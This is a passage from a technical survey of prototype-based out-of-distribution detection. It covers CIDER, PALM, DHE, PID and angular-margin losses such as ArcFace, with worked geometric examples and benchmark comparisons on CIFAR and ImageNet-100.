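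The image's cosines with the three prototypes are 0.940, −0.174 and −0.766. Dividing them by 0.1 and exponentiating gives about 12,050, 0.18 and 0.0005. The dog class gets a probability of 0.99999, and the compactness loss is 0.000015. Turning the image the remaining 20 degrees would barely lower this loss, so it practically stops tightening the cluster at this width. The dispersion loss is −5, its lowest possible value for three classes.

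Now move the cat prototype to 60 degrees and leave everything else in place.

| | Cat prototype at 120° | Cat prototype at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness loss, dog image at 20° | 0.000015 | 0.162 |
| Compactness loss, dog image at 0° | 0.0000006 | 0.007 |
| Dispersion loss | −5 | 0.98 |
| Angle from the dog–cat midpoint to either prototype | 60° | 30° |

The compactness loss now pushes the image at 20 degrees away from the cats, but turning that image back toward the dog prototype is enough to make the loss small. Once the dogs are close to 0 degrees, the loss does little to widen the gap between the classes. A classifier doesn't need a wider gap, but a detector does, because a fox midway between the two prototypes is now only 10 degrees further from the dog prototype than the dog image was.

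The dispersion loss adds the missing push between prototypes. In the loss term for the dog prototype, the cat prototype accounts for more than 99.99% of the gradient and the truck prototype for almost none. The gradient moves dog and cat features away from each other, and the two prototypes move apart as well because they are moving averages of those features.

### Measuring compactness, dispersion and separability

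Ming and colleagues measure the resulting geometry with three quantities and convert the cosines to degrees:

- Dispersion is the average cosine between pairs of prototypes. In degrees, higher is better.
- Compactness is the average cosine between a feature and the prototype of its class. In degrees, lower is better.
- Separability compares the angle from a novel feature to its nearest prototype with the same angle for a familiar feature. It is the difference between the two averages, and higher is better.

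The CIDER paper computes separability by subtracting the familiar cosine from the novel one, so a good detector has a negative value until the conversion to degrees. The paper reports 29.9 degrees for SupCon, which is also a difference between two angles, although the introduction calls it the average angular distance between familiar and novel data.

The table shows their measurements on the CIFAR-10 test set, in degrees.

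| Training | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability, CIFAR-100 | Separability, house numbers | Separability, average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| SupCon | 75.5 | 22.1 | 23.9 | 37.7 | 29.9 |
| CIDER | 87.5 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 51.7 | 42.5 |

CIDER mainly increases the separation between classes. Compared with SupCon, its prototypes are 12 degrees further apart, but its clusters are less than 1 degree tighter. The angle between prototypes is still below the ideal 96.4 degrees for ten classes.

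Adding compactness to average separability gives roughly the angle from a novel feature to its nearest prototype, which is 37 degrees for cross-entropy, 52 for SupCon and 64 for CIDER. A point midway between two CIDER prototypes would be only about 44 degrees from each, so the typical novel image lands further out than the fox in the usual drawing, which sits between two classes. The center of all ten prototypes is a better comparison. It is about 55 degrees from the prototypes with SupCon and 68 with CIDER, and this increase is close to the 12-degree increase for novel features.

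The same calculation fails for the step from cross-entropy to SupCon, where the center moves only 7 degrees but the novel features move 15. SupCon or its longer training must also have changed where novel images land relative to the classes, since the cross-entropy networks trained for only 100 epochs.

Dispersion is an average, so it can stay high even when two prototypes are close. In the three-class example, moving the cat prototype 60 degrees closer to the dog prototype lowers the measured dispersion only from 120 to 109.5 degrees, because the cat and truck prototypes move apart. It is therefore useful to also record the smallest angle between two prototypes during training, which shows where a fox would be hardest to detect.

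CIDER's better geometry improved detection only slightly on CIFAR-10. Averaged over five far-OOD datasets, FPR95 was 13.0% for CIDER, 13.7% for KNN+ (a nearest-neighbor detector) and 14.6% for SSD+ (a Mahalanobis detector), the latter two both built on SupCon. The three AUROCs were within 0.2 points of each other. CIDER's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. Separability measures an average gap, and widening that gap need not remove detection errors, which come from the few novel images that land near a prototype.

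### Results on CIFAR-100

The differences were much larger on CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95 in percent for ResNet-34.

| Novel dataset | SSD+ | KNN+ | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 31.2 | 39.2 | 23.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 79.4 | 49.0 | 16.2 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 80.9 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 57.2 | 43.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 77.7 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| Average | 67.2 | 60.2 | 46.9 |

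LSUN accounts for about half of CIDER's 13-point lead over KNN+. The two methods differ by about three points on iSUN and one point on Places365. Accuracy is nearly the same, at 75.4% for CIDER, 75.1% for SupCon and 74.6% for cross-entropy.

The choice of score explains little of CIDER's lead over SupCon. With the Mahalanobis score, CIDER's average FPR95 was 44.7%, against 67.2% for SupCon. In the same comparison, however, CIDER with nearest neighbors reached 40.9%, six points better than the 46.9% in the main results. Three runs with different random seeds averaged 46.5% (standard deviation 2.0), so 46.9% is more representative.

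CIDER and the SupCon baselines trained for 500 epochs, while the cross-entropy network used for the softmax and energy scores trained for only 200. Because CIDER also used two versions of each photograph, it processed about five times as many images as the cross-entropy network. Its lead over the energy score, 46.9% against 70.7%, therefore reflects both the new loss and longer training.

The tuning of $\alpha$ is a smaller concern. Ming and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ by average performance on the five novel test datasets, and the headline 46.9% comes from the best value, 0.5. A user who does not know what the novel inputs will be cannot choose $\alpha$ this way. But CIDER's lead over SupCon holds up in a later comparison by Zou, Wan and colleagues. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists an FPR95 of 48.9% for CIDER and 62.2%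 for KNN+.

### What the dispersion loss contributes

To separate the two losses, Ming and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with each one alone. The table gives AUROC and accuracy in percent.

| | Compactness only | Dispersion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.3 | 46.5 | 97.8 |
| LSUN | 85.8 | 69.8 | 92.8 |
| iSUN | 84.5 | 55.0 | 88.9 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 44.3 | 92.3 |
| Places365 | 79.6 | 54.8 | 74.9 |
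| Average | 85.7 | 54.1 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy | 75.3 | 2.0 | 76.1 |

The dispersion loss is useless alone because it does not pull images toward the prototypes of their classes. The compactness loss alone gives about the same average AUROC as SupCon (86.1%), so CIDER's advantage comes from adding dispersion. The size of that advantage is less certain, between two and four points, because the full method scored 89.3% here but 87.7% in the main comparison.

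The exception is Places365, where adding dispersion lowered AUROC from 79.6% to 74.9%. In the main comparison, CIDER scores 73.4% on this dataset, below KNN+ (77.6%), SSD+ (79.9%) and even the softmax score of an ordinary network (74.2%). Results vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs, but the mean was only 73.0%, so one unlucky run does not explain the low score. The problem does not show up in FPR95, where CIDER is one point better than KNN+.

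Part of the explanation may be that many photographs in Places365 are not really novel. CIFAR-100 has classes for forests, mountains, seas, roads, houses, bridges and castles, all of which are common in Places365's scenes. A detector that accepts a photograph of a mountain as familiar is correct, but its answer is scored as an error. CIFAR-10 has no such classes, and when it was the training set, CIDER's AUROC on Places365 was 94.1%, less than one point below KNN+.

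Equal spacing may also be a poor fit for 100 related classes. The dispersion loss pushes forest and mountain to be as far apart as forest and truck. To achieve this, the network has to emphasize whatever distinguishes one type of landscape from another, and an unfamiliar landscape may then fall well inside one cluster instead of between several. The ablation does not distinguish between these explanations.

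If equal spacing is the problem, CIDER should also struggle with other novel images that resemble the training classes. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. With CIFAR-100 for training and CIFAR-10 as the novel set, CIDER had an AUROC of 73.3%, against 75.9% for KNN+ and 76.3% for the softmax score. KNN+ also beat CIDER on LSUN-FIX (75.4% against 70.3%) and ImageNet-FIX (80.0% against 77.5%). CIDER led only on ImageNet-RESIZE, with 87.6% against 84.9%. Both ImageNet collections contain ImageNet photographs, so that lead may be partly due to how the photographs were resized. Replacing SupCon with CIDER may therefore help or hurt on near-OOD inputs, even though it clearly helps with most far-OOD inputs.

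### Spreading the prototypes before training

Zou and colleagues object that CIDER has to spread its prototypes while the network is still learning, and may get stuck in a poor arrangement. Their method, DHE (discriminative hyperspherical embedding), places the prototypes first and then keeps them fixed. It starts from the average feature of each class and minimizes

$$L_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i} e^{\left(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j+\frac{1}{C-1}\right)^2/T}\right).$$

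Each exponent is zero only when that pair has exactly the cosine of the simplex. The network then trains with the compactness loss alone.

The theory behind DHE is weaker than the paper's title suggests. According to one theorem, the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. This cannot hold for every network, because neither distance depends on where the network places novel images. According to another theorem, only the simplex maximizes the sum of squared distances between prototypes, but with four classes, putting two prototypes at the north pole and two at the south pole gives the same sum. The loss avoids this problem because it penalizes every pair separately.

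DHE lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from CIDER's 48.9% to 43.5%, but AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 87.8%. The clearer benefit is speed. Zou and colleagues measured 131 seconds per epoch for CIDER, 50 for both SupCon and DHE, and 41 for cross-entropy, so 500 epochs take about 18 hours with CIDER and 7 with DHE. They attribute CIDER's slowness to its moving average. That step requires very little arithmetic, but the published algorithm updates the prototypes one image at a time, 1,024 times per batch, so better code might remove much of the difference.

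Fixed prototypes also remove $\alpha$ and the risk of blocking the dispersion gradient. They are the simpler choice when the feature space has enough dimensions to hold a simplex with one vertex per training class.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100

Ming and colleagues tested CIDER on datasets as large as ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-100, they took a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet, froze its first three blocks, and trained the last block and the projection head for ten epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.01. They fine-tuned another network the same way with SupCon and scored both using nearest neighbors. CIDER had the higher AUROC on all four novel datasets, one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures.

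Both losses started from the same pretrained network, so the comparison between them is fair. It is weaker evidence of how well CIDER would do on a large dataset without pretraining. The pretrained network had already learned to distinguish ImageNet's other 900 classes, and may have kept features that also separate novel inputs from the chosen 100. A network trained only on those 100 classes would be less likely to learn such features.

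## Using several prototypes per class

CIDER gives every class one prototype, however varied its images are. Suppose again that the dog images form two clumps, close-ups and distant shots, this time on a circle. The clumps are centered at −40 and +40 degrees, and each extends 10 degrees to either side of its center. With a single dog prototype at 0 degrees, the threshold has to be 50 degrees to accept every dog, so it also accepts a fox at 0 degrees. With a prototype at the center of each clump, a threshold of 10 degrees accepts the same dogs and rejects the fox, which is 40 degrees from the nearest prototype. On the surface of a ball, the same change would shrink the accepted region to about a twelfth of its size.

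Training can also pull the two clumps together, which removes some of the variation within the class. The pull is stronger when there are more classes. For a dog image 40 degrees from its own prototype and at right angles to all the others, CIDER's compactness loss at a temperature of 0.1 is 0.004 with ten classes and 0.046 with a hundred. The cluster can therefore stay wide when there are only ten classes.

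Using several prototypes per class mainly helps during training, because each clump can tighten without having to merge with the others. It matters less for scoring, since a nearest-neighbor score already handles separate clumps.

### PALM's mixture of prototypes

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give each class $K$ prototypes, six by default. Their method, PALM, replaces CIDER's single von Mises-Fisher density with a weighted sum of such densities:

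$$p(z_i \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}^c\, Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\,\mu_k^c\cdot z_i}.$$

The main loss is again the negative log probability of the correct class:

$$L_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_k w_{i,k}^{y_i}\,e^{\mu_k^{y_i}\cdot z_i/T}}{\sum_c\sum_k w_{i,k}^{c}\,e^{\mu_k^{c}\cdot z_i/T}}.$$

PALM gives each image its own prototype weights, whereas an ordinary mixture uses the same weights for every image in a class. If a distant shot has nearly all its weight on one prototype, training moves its embedding toward that prototype, and the other five have little effect. The denominator of the loss also needs weights for the prototypes of other classes, but the paper describes only how to assign an image to prototypes within its own class, so it is worth checking the published code before reimplementing the loss.

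For each batch, PALM does the following:

1. Compute the normalized outputs $z$ of the projection head, as in CIDER.
2. Within each class, compute $e^{\mu_k\cdot z_i/0.05}$ for every prototype and image.
3. Rescale the rows and columns of this table in turn, three times. This procedure, the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, moves the table toward one in which all images have the same total weight and all prototypes receive an equal share of it. The aim is to stop every image from choosing the same prototype.
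4. Keep the five largest weights of each image and set the sixth to zero.
5. Move each prototype toward the weighted sum of its images, with $\alpha=0.999$:

$$\mu_k^c \leftarrow \text{normalize}\Big(\alpha\mu_k^c+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} w_{i,k}^c z_i\Big).$$

6. Compute the losses and update the network.

Requiring equal shares is odd when one appearance is rarer than another. If a batch contains three close-ups and one distant shot, exact balance requires a third of each close-up's weight to go to the distant-shot prototype. In the example above, where the prototypes are 80 degrees apart, three rounds of rescaling leave the shares far from equal, and only about two millionths of each close-up's weight goes to the wrong prototype. The constraint has much more effect when the prototypes are close together.

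### The contrast between prototypes

PALM adds a second loss that involves only the prototypes:

$$L_{\text{proto}} = -\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\log\frac{\sum_{k'\ne k}e^{\mu_k^c\cdot\mu_{k'}^c/T_p}}{\sum_{c'\ne c}\sum_{k''}e^{\mu_k^c\cdot\mu_{k''}^{c'}/T_p}}, \qquad T_p=0.5.$$

PALM's prototype contrastive loss pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, like CIDER's dispersion loss, and also pulls prototypes of the same class together. On its own, this loss would be lowest if each class's six prototypes merged into one point and the classes formed a simplex, which would reduce PALM to a single-prototype method. The assignment of images to prototypes has to keep each class's prototypes apart.

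As in CIDER, the gradient of this loss reaches the network only through the features just added to the moving average. With $\alpha=0.999$, the update formula multiplies that gradient by 0.001 at most. The loss still seems to matter a surprising amount. Removing it raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 28.0% to 33.8%. Part of that difference may be due to chance, since PALM's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs.

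### PALM against CIDER

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34 and the nearest-neighbor score, using FPR95 in percent.

| Novel dataset | CIDER | PALM |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| LSUN | 30.2 | 14.6 |
| iSUN | 46.0 | 30.8 |
| Textures | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Places365 | 79.9 | 61.9 |
| Average | 40.9 | 30.2 |

PALM normally uses a Mahalanobis score instead, which lowers its average to 28.0%. Over three runs, PALM averaged 31.3% and CIDER averaged 46.5%, so the improvement is somewhere between 10 and 15 points. PALM also does much better on Places365, where CIDER was weakest.

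PALM and CIDER differ in more than the number of prototypes. PALM uses a weight decay of 0.000001, a hundredth of CIDER's. It is also very sensitive to temperature. Halving the temperature from 0.1 raised the average FPR95 to 49.7%, and doubling it raised the average to 52.9%. Varying only the number of prototypes is a better test, and when Lu and colleagues did this, they found that one per class was worse than several.

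On CIFAR-10, PALM had an average FPR95 of 15.0%, slightly worse than CIDER's 13.0%, although its AUROC was 0.3 points higher. If variety within classes fully explained PALM's advantage, the advantage should be larger on CIFAR-10, because classes such as "dog" and "bird" are broader than most CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR-10 leaves less room for improvement, but the result still suggests there are other causes too.

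When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, PALM had an average FPR95 of 33.2%, compared with 37.5% for CIDER. SSD+, which uses no prototypes, had an even lower FPR95 of 32.4%, but its AUROC was worse (92.6% against PALM's 94.1%).

The extra prototypes add little training time. An epoch on CIFAR-100 took 19.9 seconds with PALM, 19.2 with SupCon and 23.7 with CIDER. CIDER was only about 23% slower than SupCon here, which supports the suspicion that inefficient code caused the much larger gap measured by Zou and colleagues.

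### Choosing the number before training

PALM gives an apple class as many prototypes as a class with far more varied images. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose a number for each class once, before training starts. They take features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and fit Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to each class. They then pick the number $k$ that minimizes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

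$$N(k)\ln n_c - 2\ln \hat L_c(k),$$

where $N(k)$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, $n_c$ the number of images in the class and $\hat L_c(k)$ the highest likelihood the mixture can reach. With 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, an extra component has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.1 for every parameter it adds. Training then proceeds much as in PALM.

The method, called APM, is meant to prevent collisions between prototypes of different classes. In a PALM network, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a cosine above 0.99 with a prototype of another class. Leopard prototypes collided with tiger prototypes, rose with tulip, and bus with train. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, in percent, for different ways of choosing the number of prototypes per class.

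| Prototypes per class | FPR95 | AUROC | Colliding prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class (PALM) | 33.4 | 92.5 | 55 |
| Random | 32.7 | 91.8 | 25 |
| BIC numbers, shuffled among classes | 30.8 | 92.4 | 18 |
| BIC numbers, correctly assigned (APM) | 30.1 | 92.6 | 0 |

Most of the 3.3-point improvement in FPR95 doesn't depend on matching the number of prototypes to each class. When Peng and colleagues shuffled these numbers among the classes, FPR95 rose by only 0.7 points, less than APM's standard deviation of 1.3. This counts against their conclusion that each class needs its own correct number. Even the 3.3-point improvement is uncertain, because PALM's own three runs averaged 31.3%.

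The absence of collisions also depends on the chosen threshold. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to about 8 degrees, and the closest prototypes of different classes in the APM network were only about 9 degrees apart. In any case, confusing a leopard with a tiger is a classification error, and a novelty detector can correctly accept both without telling them apart.

The complete method, called APEX, also changes the score by dividing the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a number that is larger when the class's prototypes are closer to their own images and farther from other classes. This lowered the average FPR95 from 30.1% to 29.3%, a drop that is again smaller than the variation between runs.

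### Splitting and removing prototypes during training

In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng and colleagues adjust the number of prototypes during training. Their method, PID, keeps PALM's two kinds of loss and adds two rules.

From epoch 200 to 250, the birth rule splits a prototype in two if the variance of its images is more than twice the average for the class's prototypes. It makes the split along the direction in which those images vary most. A class with only one or two prototypes can never trigger a split, because twice the average is then at least the sum of the variances, which no single variance can exceed. The rule also never splits a prototype if all the prototypes in its class have equal variance.

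The death rule applies from epoch 250 to 300 and removes prototypes with a low boundary score,

$$B_k^c = \frac{\min_{j\ne c,\,k'}\left(1-\mu_k^c\cdot\mu_{k'}^j\right)}{\min_{k'\ne k}\left(1-\mu_k^c\cdot\mu_{k'}^c\right)}.$$

The numerator is the distance to the nearest prototype of another class, and the denominator is the distance to the nearest other prototype of the same class. The rule flags a prototype for removal if its score is below 2.5. In the opening example, the two dog prototypes are 80 degrees apart. If the nearest cat prototype is 90 degrees from each, both dog prototypes score $1/0.83=1.2$ and are flagged. The rule thus penalizes classes with widely separated appearances, which were the reason for using several prototypes per class.

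On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168. If every class keeps at least one, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. Yet PID has the lowest reported far-OOD error of these methods, so a low error evidently doesn't require a large final number of prototypes.

With both the birth and death rules, the average FPR95 was 25.3%. It was 34.4% without the death rule, 41.2% without the birth rule and 43.0% without either. The improvement on earlier work is smaller than the 18-point difference between using both rules and using neither, since PALM reached 33.4% in the same comparison.

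The gain also depends on setting the birth factor to exactly 2.0. FPR95 rose to 36.7% at 1.9 and to 38.6% at 2.1. None of the five other values tested did better than PALM. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. A user without the novel test images would have no obvious way to find the right value.

The results are worse on novel images similar to the training images. The next table gives the average FPR95 on five far-OOD datasets and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. All the figures come from PID's comparison.

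| Method | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax score | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| KNN+ | 60.2 | 75.9 |
| CIDER | 47.0 | 73.3 |
| PALM | 33.4 | 70.2 |
| PID | 25.3 | 67.7 |

Each method in the table detects far-OOD images better than the one above it, but detects CIFAR-10 images worse. For novel inputs like the fox, the plain softmax score would work better than any of the prototype methods.

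### What well-spaced single prototypes can guarantee

DHE, which fixes one prototype per class before training, takes the opposite approach. Besides their theorems on spacing and false positives, Zou and colleagues prove a result about the threshold $\tau$ below which a detector rejects an input. If the scores $S$ of familiar inputs have mean $\mathbb{E}[S]$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, any threshold

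$$\tau \le \mathbb{E}[S]-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

rejects at most a share $\alpha$ of them. This is true for any distribution, but very cautious. For $\alpha=0.05$ it puts the threshold 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, when 1.6 would be enough for bell-shaped scores. The lemma is also printed the wrong way round, as a condition that every valid threshold must meet.

The spacing theorem shows that the sum of squared distances between prototypes is at most $C^2$. The simplex reaches this limit, and so do other arrangements. Neither result shows whether one prototype is enough for a varied class.

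With the nearest-neighbor score on CIFAR-100, DHE's average FPR95 was 43.5%, compared with 30.2% for PALM in its own paper, so better spacing alone doesn't seem to explain PALM's results. DHE's placement also doesn't extend directly to PALM's 600 prototypes, which are far too many for a simplex in 128 dimensions.

### One prototype and two views of a time series

Outside images, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* handles variety without adding prototypes. Its method, HyperTF, gives one encoder each recording's signal over time and another encoder the strength of its frequencies. Both train against the same single prototype per class, using cross-entropy on cosines, and another loss term pulls the two features of a recording together.

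The experiments use 158 datasets, each serving in turn as the familiar one while the others supply novel inputs. On multichannel recordings, HyperTF had an FPR95 of 6.1% for novel datasets of the same type, such as other heart recordings, compared with 13.8% for CIDER. On single-channel recordings, HyperTF and SSD+ both had an FPR95 of 12.9%.

In an ablation on the multichannel data, improving the input representation helped more than adding a loss to separate the prototypes. With nearest-neighbor scoring, replacing ordinary cross-entropy with the cosine version lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 20.7% to 11.6%. Adding a learned input layer and random crops lowered it to 10.2%, and adding the frequency encoder with its consistency term lowered it to 7.9%. Adding CIDER's separation loss without the frequency encoder raised it to 12.5%. With a Mahalanobis score on normalized features, the frequency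 encoder did not improve near-OOD FPR95, which was 6.2% with it and 5.9% without it.

### When to add prototypes

Several prototypes per class are worth trying when the training set has many classes and the expected novel inputs clearly differ from them. PALM with six prototypes per class is the sensible starting point, since choosing the number separately for each class has brought little reliable improvement. With ten classes, or with novel inputs that resemble the known ones, there is little evidence that using several prototypes justifies the extra settings.

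A fair trial compares six prototypes with one over several runs each, with the same temperature, weight decay and score. PALM's standard deviation is 3.9 points, so two runs that differ only in their random seed can easily be 5 points apart, which is more than the improvement reported for APM.

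## Angular margins borrowed from face recognition

CIDER needs a second loss to widen the gaps between classes. Face recognition researchers had already done this with a single loss. They kept cross-entropy on cosines but required the correct class to score higher than the others by a set amount, called the margin.

A face recognition system usually has to handle people who were not in its training set. In *SphereFace* (2017), Liu, Wen and colleagues trained a network on about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people and tested it on other people. The classification layer had no outputs for these new people, so they discarded it and compared photographs by the cosine between their features. For nearest-neighbor matching to be perfect, any two photographs of one person must be closer together than any two photographs of different people. Cross-entropy training does not require this. As *LVFace*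 (2025) notes, it assumes that every input belongs to a known category, so each feature only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. Features from two people's photographs can then lie just either side of that boundary, closer to each other than to features from most photographs of the same person.

### Three kinds of margin

The starting point is cosine softmax, which is cross-entropy with normalized features, normalized class weights and no biases:

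$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{e^{s\cos\theta_y}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class $j$, and $s$ is the scale that NormFace showed such losses need. A margin loss replaces $\cos\theta_y$, the term for the correct class, with something smaller. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, write the three main versions as one formula:

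$$g(\theta_y) = \cos(m_1\theta_y + m_2) - m_3.$$

SphereFace multiplies the angle, with $m_1=4$. CosFace, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtracts $m_3=0.35$ from the cosine. ArcFace adds $m_2=0.5$ radians, or 28.6 degrees, to the angle. (The original SphereFace also normalizes only the weights, so the feature's length takes the place of $s$.)

The table shows how each margin affects a feature 40 degrees from its class's weight vector. For a feature on the arc between two weight vectors, the last two columns give the largest angle from its own class's vector at which it still counts as correct under the loss.

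| Loss | $g(\theta)$ | Value at 40° | Limit, vectors 90° apart | Limit, vectors 60° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | $\cos\theta$ | 0.77 | 45° | 30° |
| SphereFace | $\cos 4\theta$ | −0.94 | 18° | 12° |
| CosFace | $\cos\theta-0.35$ | 0.42 | 30.7° | 9.5° |
| ArcFace | $\cos(\theta+28.6°)$ | 0.36 | 30.7° | 15.7° |

For ArcFace, setting $\theta+28.6°$ equal to the angle to the other class gives the limit. For weight vectors $\alpha$ apart, it is $(\alpha-28.6°)/2$, which leaves an empty band of 28.6 degrees between the two classes whatever $\alpha$ is. SphereFace's band shrinks from 54 to 36 degrees as the vectors move from 90 to 60 degrees apart. Wang and colleagues object that similar classes, which need the most separation, get the least. CosFace's band widens from 29 to 41 degrees over the same range.

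The margin applies only during training. At test time, the boundary between two classes is again halfway between them.

### The pull on a correctly classified image

Suppose the dog and cat weight vectors are 90 degrees apart, and a dog image lies between them, 40 degrees from the dog vector and 50 from the cat vector. Its cosines with the two vectors are 0.77 and 0.64, so the network classifies it correctly. At $s=64$, the scale used for faces, the cosine softmax loss is 0.0004 and training barely moves the image. ArcFace replaces 0.77 with 0.36, which is below the cat's 0.64, and the loss is 17.8. Training therefore keeps pulling the image toward the dog vector until the pull fades at about 28 degrees from it.

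The pull also depends on where the other classes are. In 512 dimensions, a dog image can lie 40 degrees from the dog vector in a direction perpendicular to all nine other weight vectors. Its cosines with them are then zero, and at $s=64$ even the ArcFace loss is negligible. At this scale, a margin tightens a cluster on the sides that face other classes but can leave it wide elsewhere. At $s=10$, ArcFace would still pull this image toward the dog vector with a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.004 for cosine softmax.

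Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace with cosine softmax on a ResNet-50 trained on faces. ArcFace reduced the average angle between a photograph and the mean for that person from 50.5 to 38.5 degrees on the training set, and from 34.0 to 28.1 degrees on new people. The angle between a new person's mean and the nearest other mean rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees. When they replaced the margin with a direct penalty on the angle to the class vector, the average angle to the mean on the training set fell to 17.5 degrees, but the nearest means were then only 24.1 degrees apart.

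In face recognition, the accuracy gain came from the margin, not the cosines. On AgeDB-30, a test of matching faces across ages, Deng and colleagues measured 92.3% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, 88.7% with cosine softmax and 95.2% with ArcFace. The choice between CosFace and ArcFace matters much less. *ExpFace* (2025) trained both in the same way on three datasets, and their verification accuracies on six test sets never differed by more than 0.9 points.

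### Comparing two strangers or rejecting one

Face verification compares two photographs of people the network has never seen, so it doesn't matter whether either photograph lies near someone from the training set. A network could place every new face inside some training person's cluster and still verify faces well, as long as it placed different new people apart. A novelty detector with the same features would fail because it compares each input with the known classes. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, the detector needs foxes to be far from dogs, but the distance between two foxes doesn't matter.

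The argument for compactness also applies to novelty detection. If new photographs of known classes stay close to their class vector, the detector can use a stricter threshold, and the face measurements suggest that margins tighten clusters even for people not seen in training. The claim about the empty band does not apply, because the loss keeps only training images out of the band, and images of an unseen class, such as foxes, can still fall inside it.

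The training sets differ too. To separate 10,575 people, a network has to learn many of the ways faces vary, and these also distinguish people it wasn't trained on. Separating the ten classes of CIFAR-10 requires far less detail, so success on new faces is weak evidence that a network trained on CIFAR-10 will separate foxes from dogs.

### Cosine softmax without a margin

Two of the clearest successes in novelty detection use cosine softmax with no margin at all. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, use the largest cosine as the novelty score. The network predicts the scale separately for each image:

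$$s = \exp\{\mathrm{BN}(w_s\cdot h + b_s)\},$$

where BN is batch normalization, a standard rescaling layer. The table gives AUROC in percent for a Wide ResNet, averaged over five runs. The Mahalanobis detector had an advantage here, because its settings were tuned on examples from the same novel dataset.

| Training set | Novel inputs | Softmax score | Mahalanobis, tuned | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
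| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 89.2 | 99.2 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.8 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 76.7 | 97.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 92.5 |

When Techapanurak and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector on one novel dataset and tested it on others, its results varied widely. The cosine method has no detection settings to tune, but it lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100.

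Much of the gain may come from the predicted scale. With resized Tiny ImageNet as the novel dataset, adding a predicted scale to ordinary logits, without cosines, raised AUROC from 89.2% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. The full method reached 97.7% and 95.8%, of which 2.5 and 4.5 points came from removing weight decay from the last layer.

It is also unclear whether the method works by making clusters compact. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the familiar classes looked less compact than in the ordinary network, but they overlapped less with the novel images. Such plots distort distances, so they are weak evidence about compactness. Techapanurak and colleagues leave open why their method works.

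In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023) instead fix the scale at 10 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100, the values that gave the best classification accuracy. Their score divides the length of the raw feature by a Mahalanobis distance, which they compute in each block of the network and multiply across blocks. In the last block, they normalize the feature first.

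They justify using the feature length by writing the cosine and the class probability as two proportional fractions and then matching the denominators. This step is invalid because proportional fractions can have different denominators, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. Their experiment is more persuasive. When they blended CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers, the features became shorter as the share of the house number increased. This agrees with what Haas and colleagues and Regmi and colleagues found about feature length after normalized training.

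With a DenseNet, Noh and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on CIFAR-100, averaged over house numbers and five sets of resized or cropped photographs. The best competing results were 99.2% and 97.4%, but these came from earlier papers. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary cross-entropy. They also converted an ordinary network by fine-tuning only its last block and classifier for 20 epochs, which gave similar detection results but lowered accuracy by up to one point.

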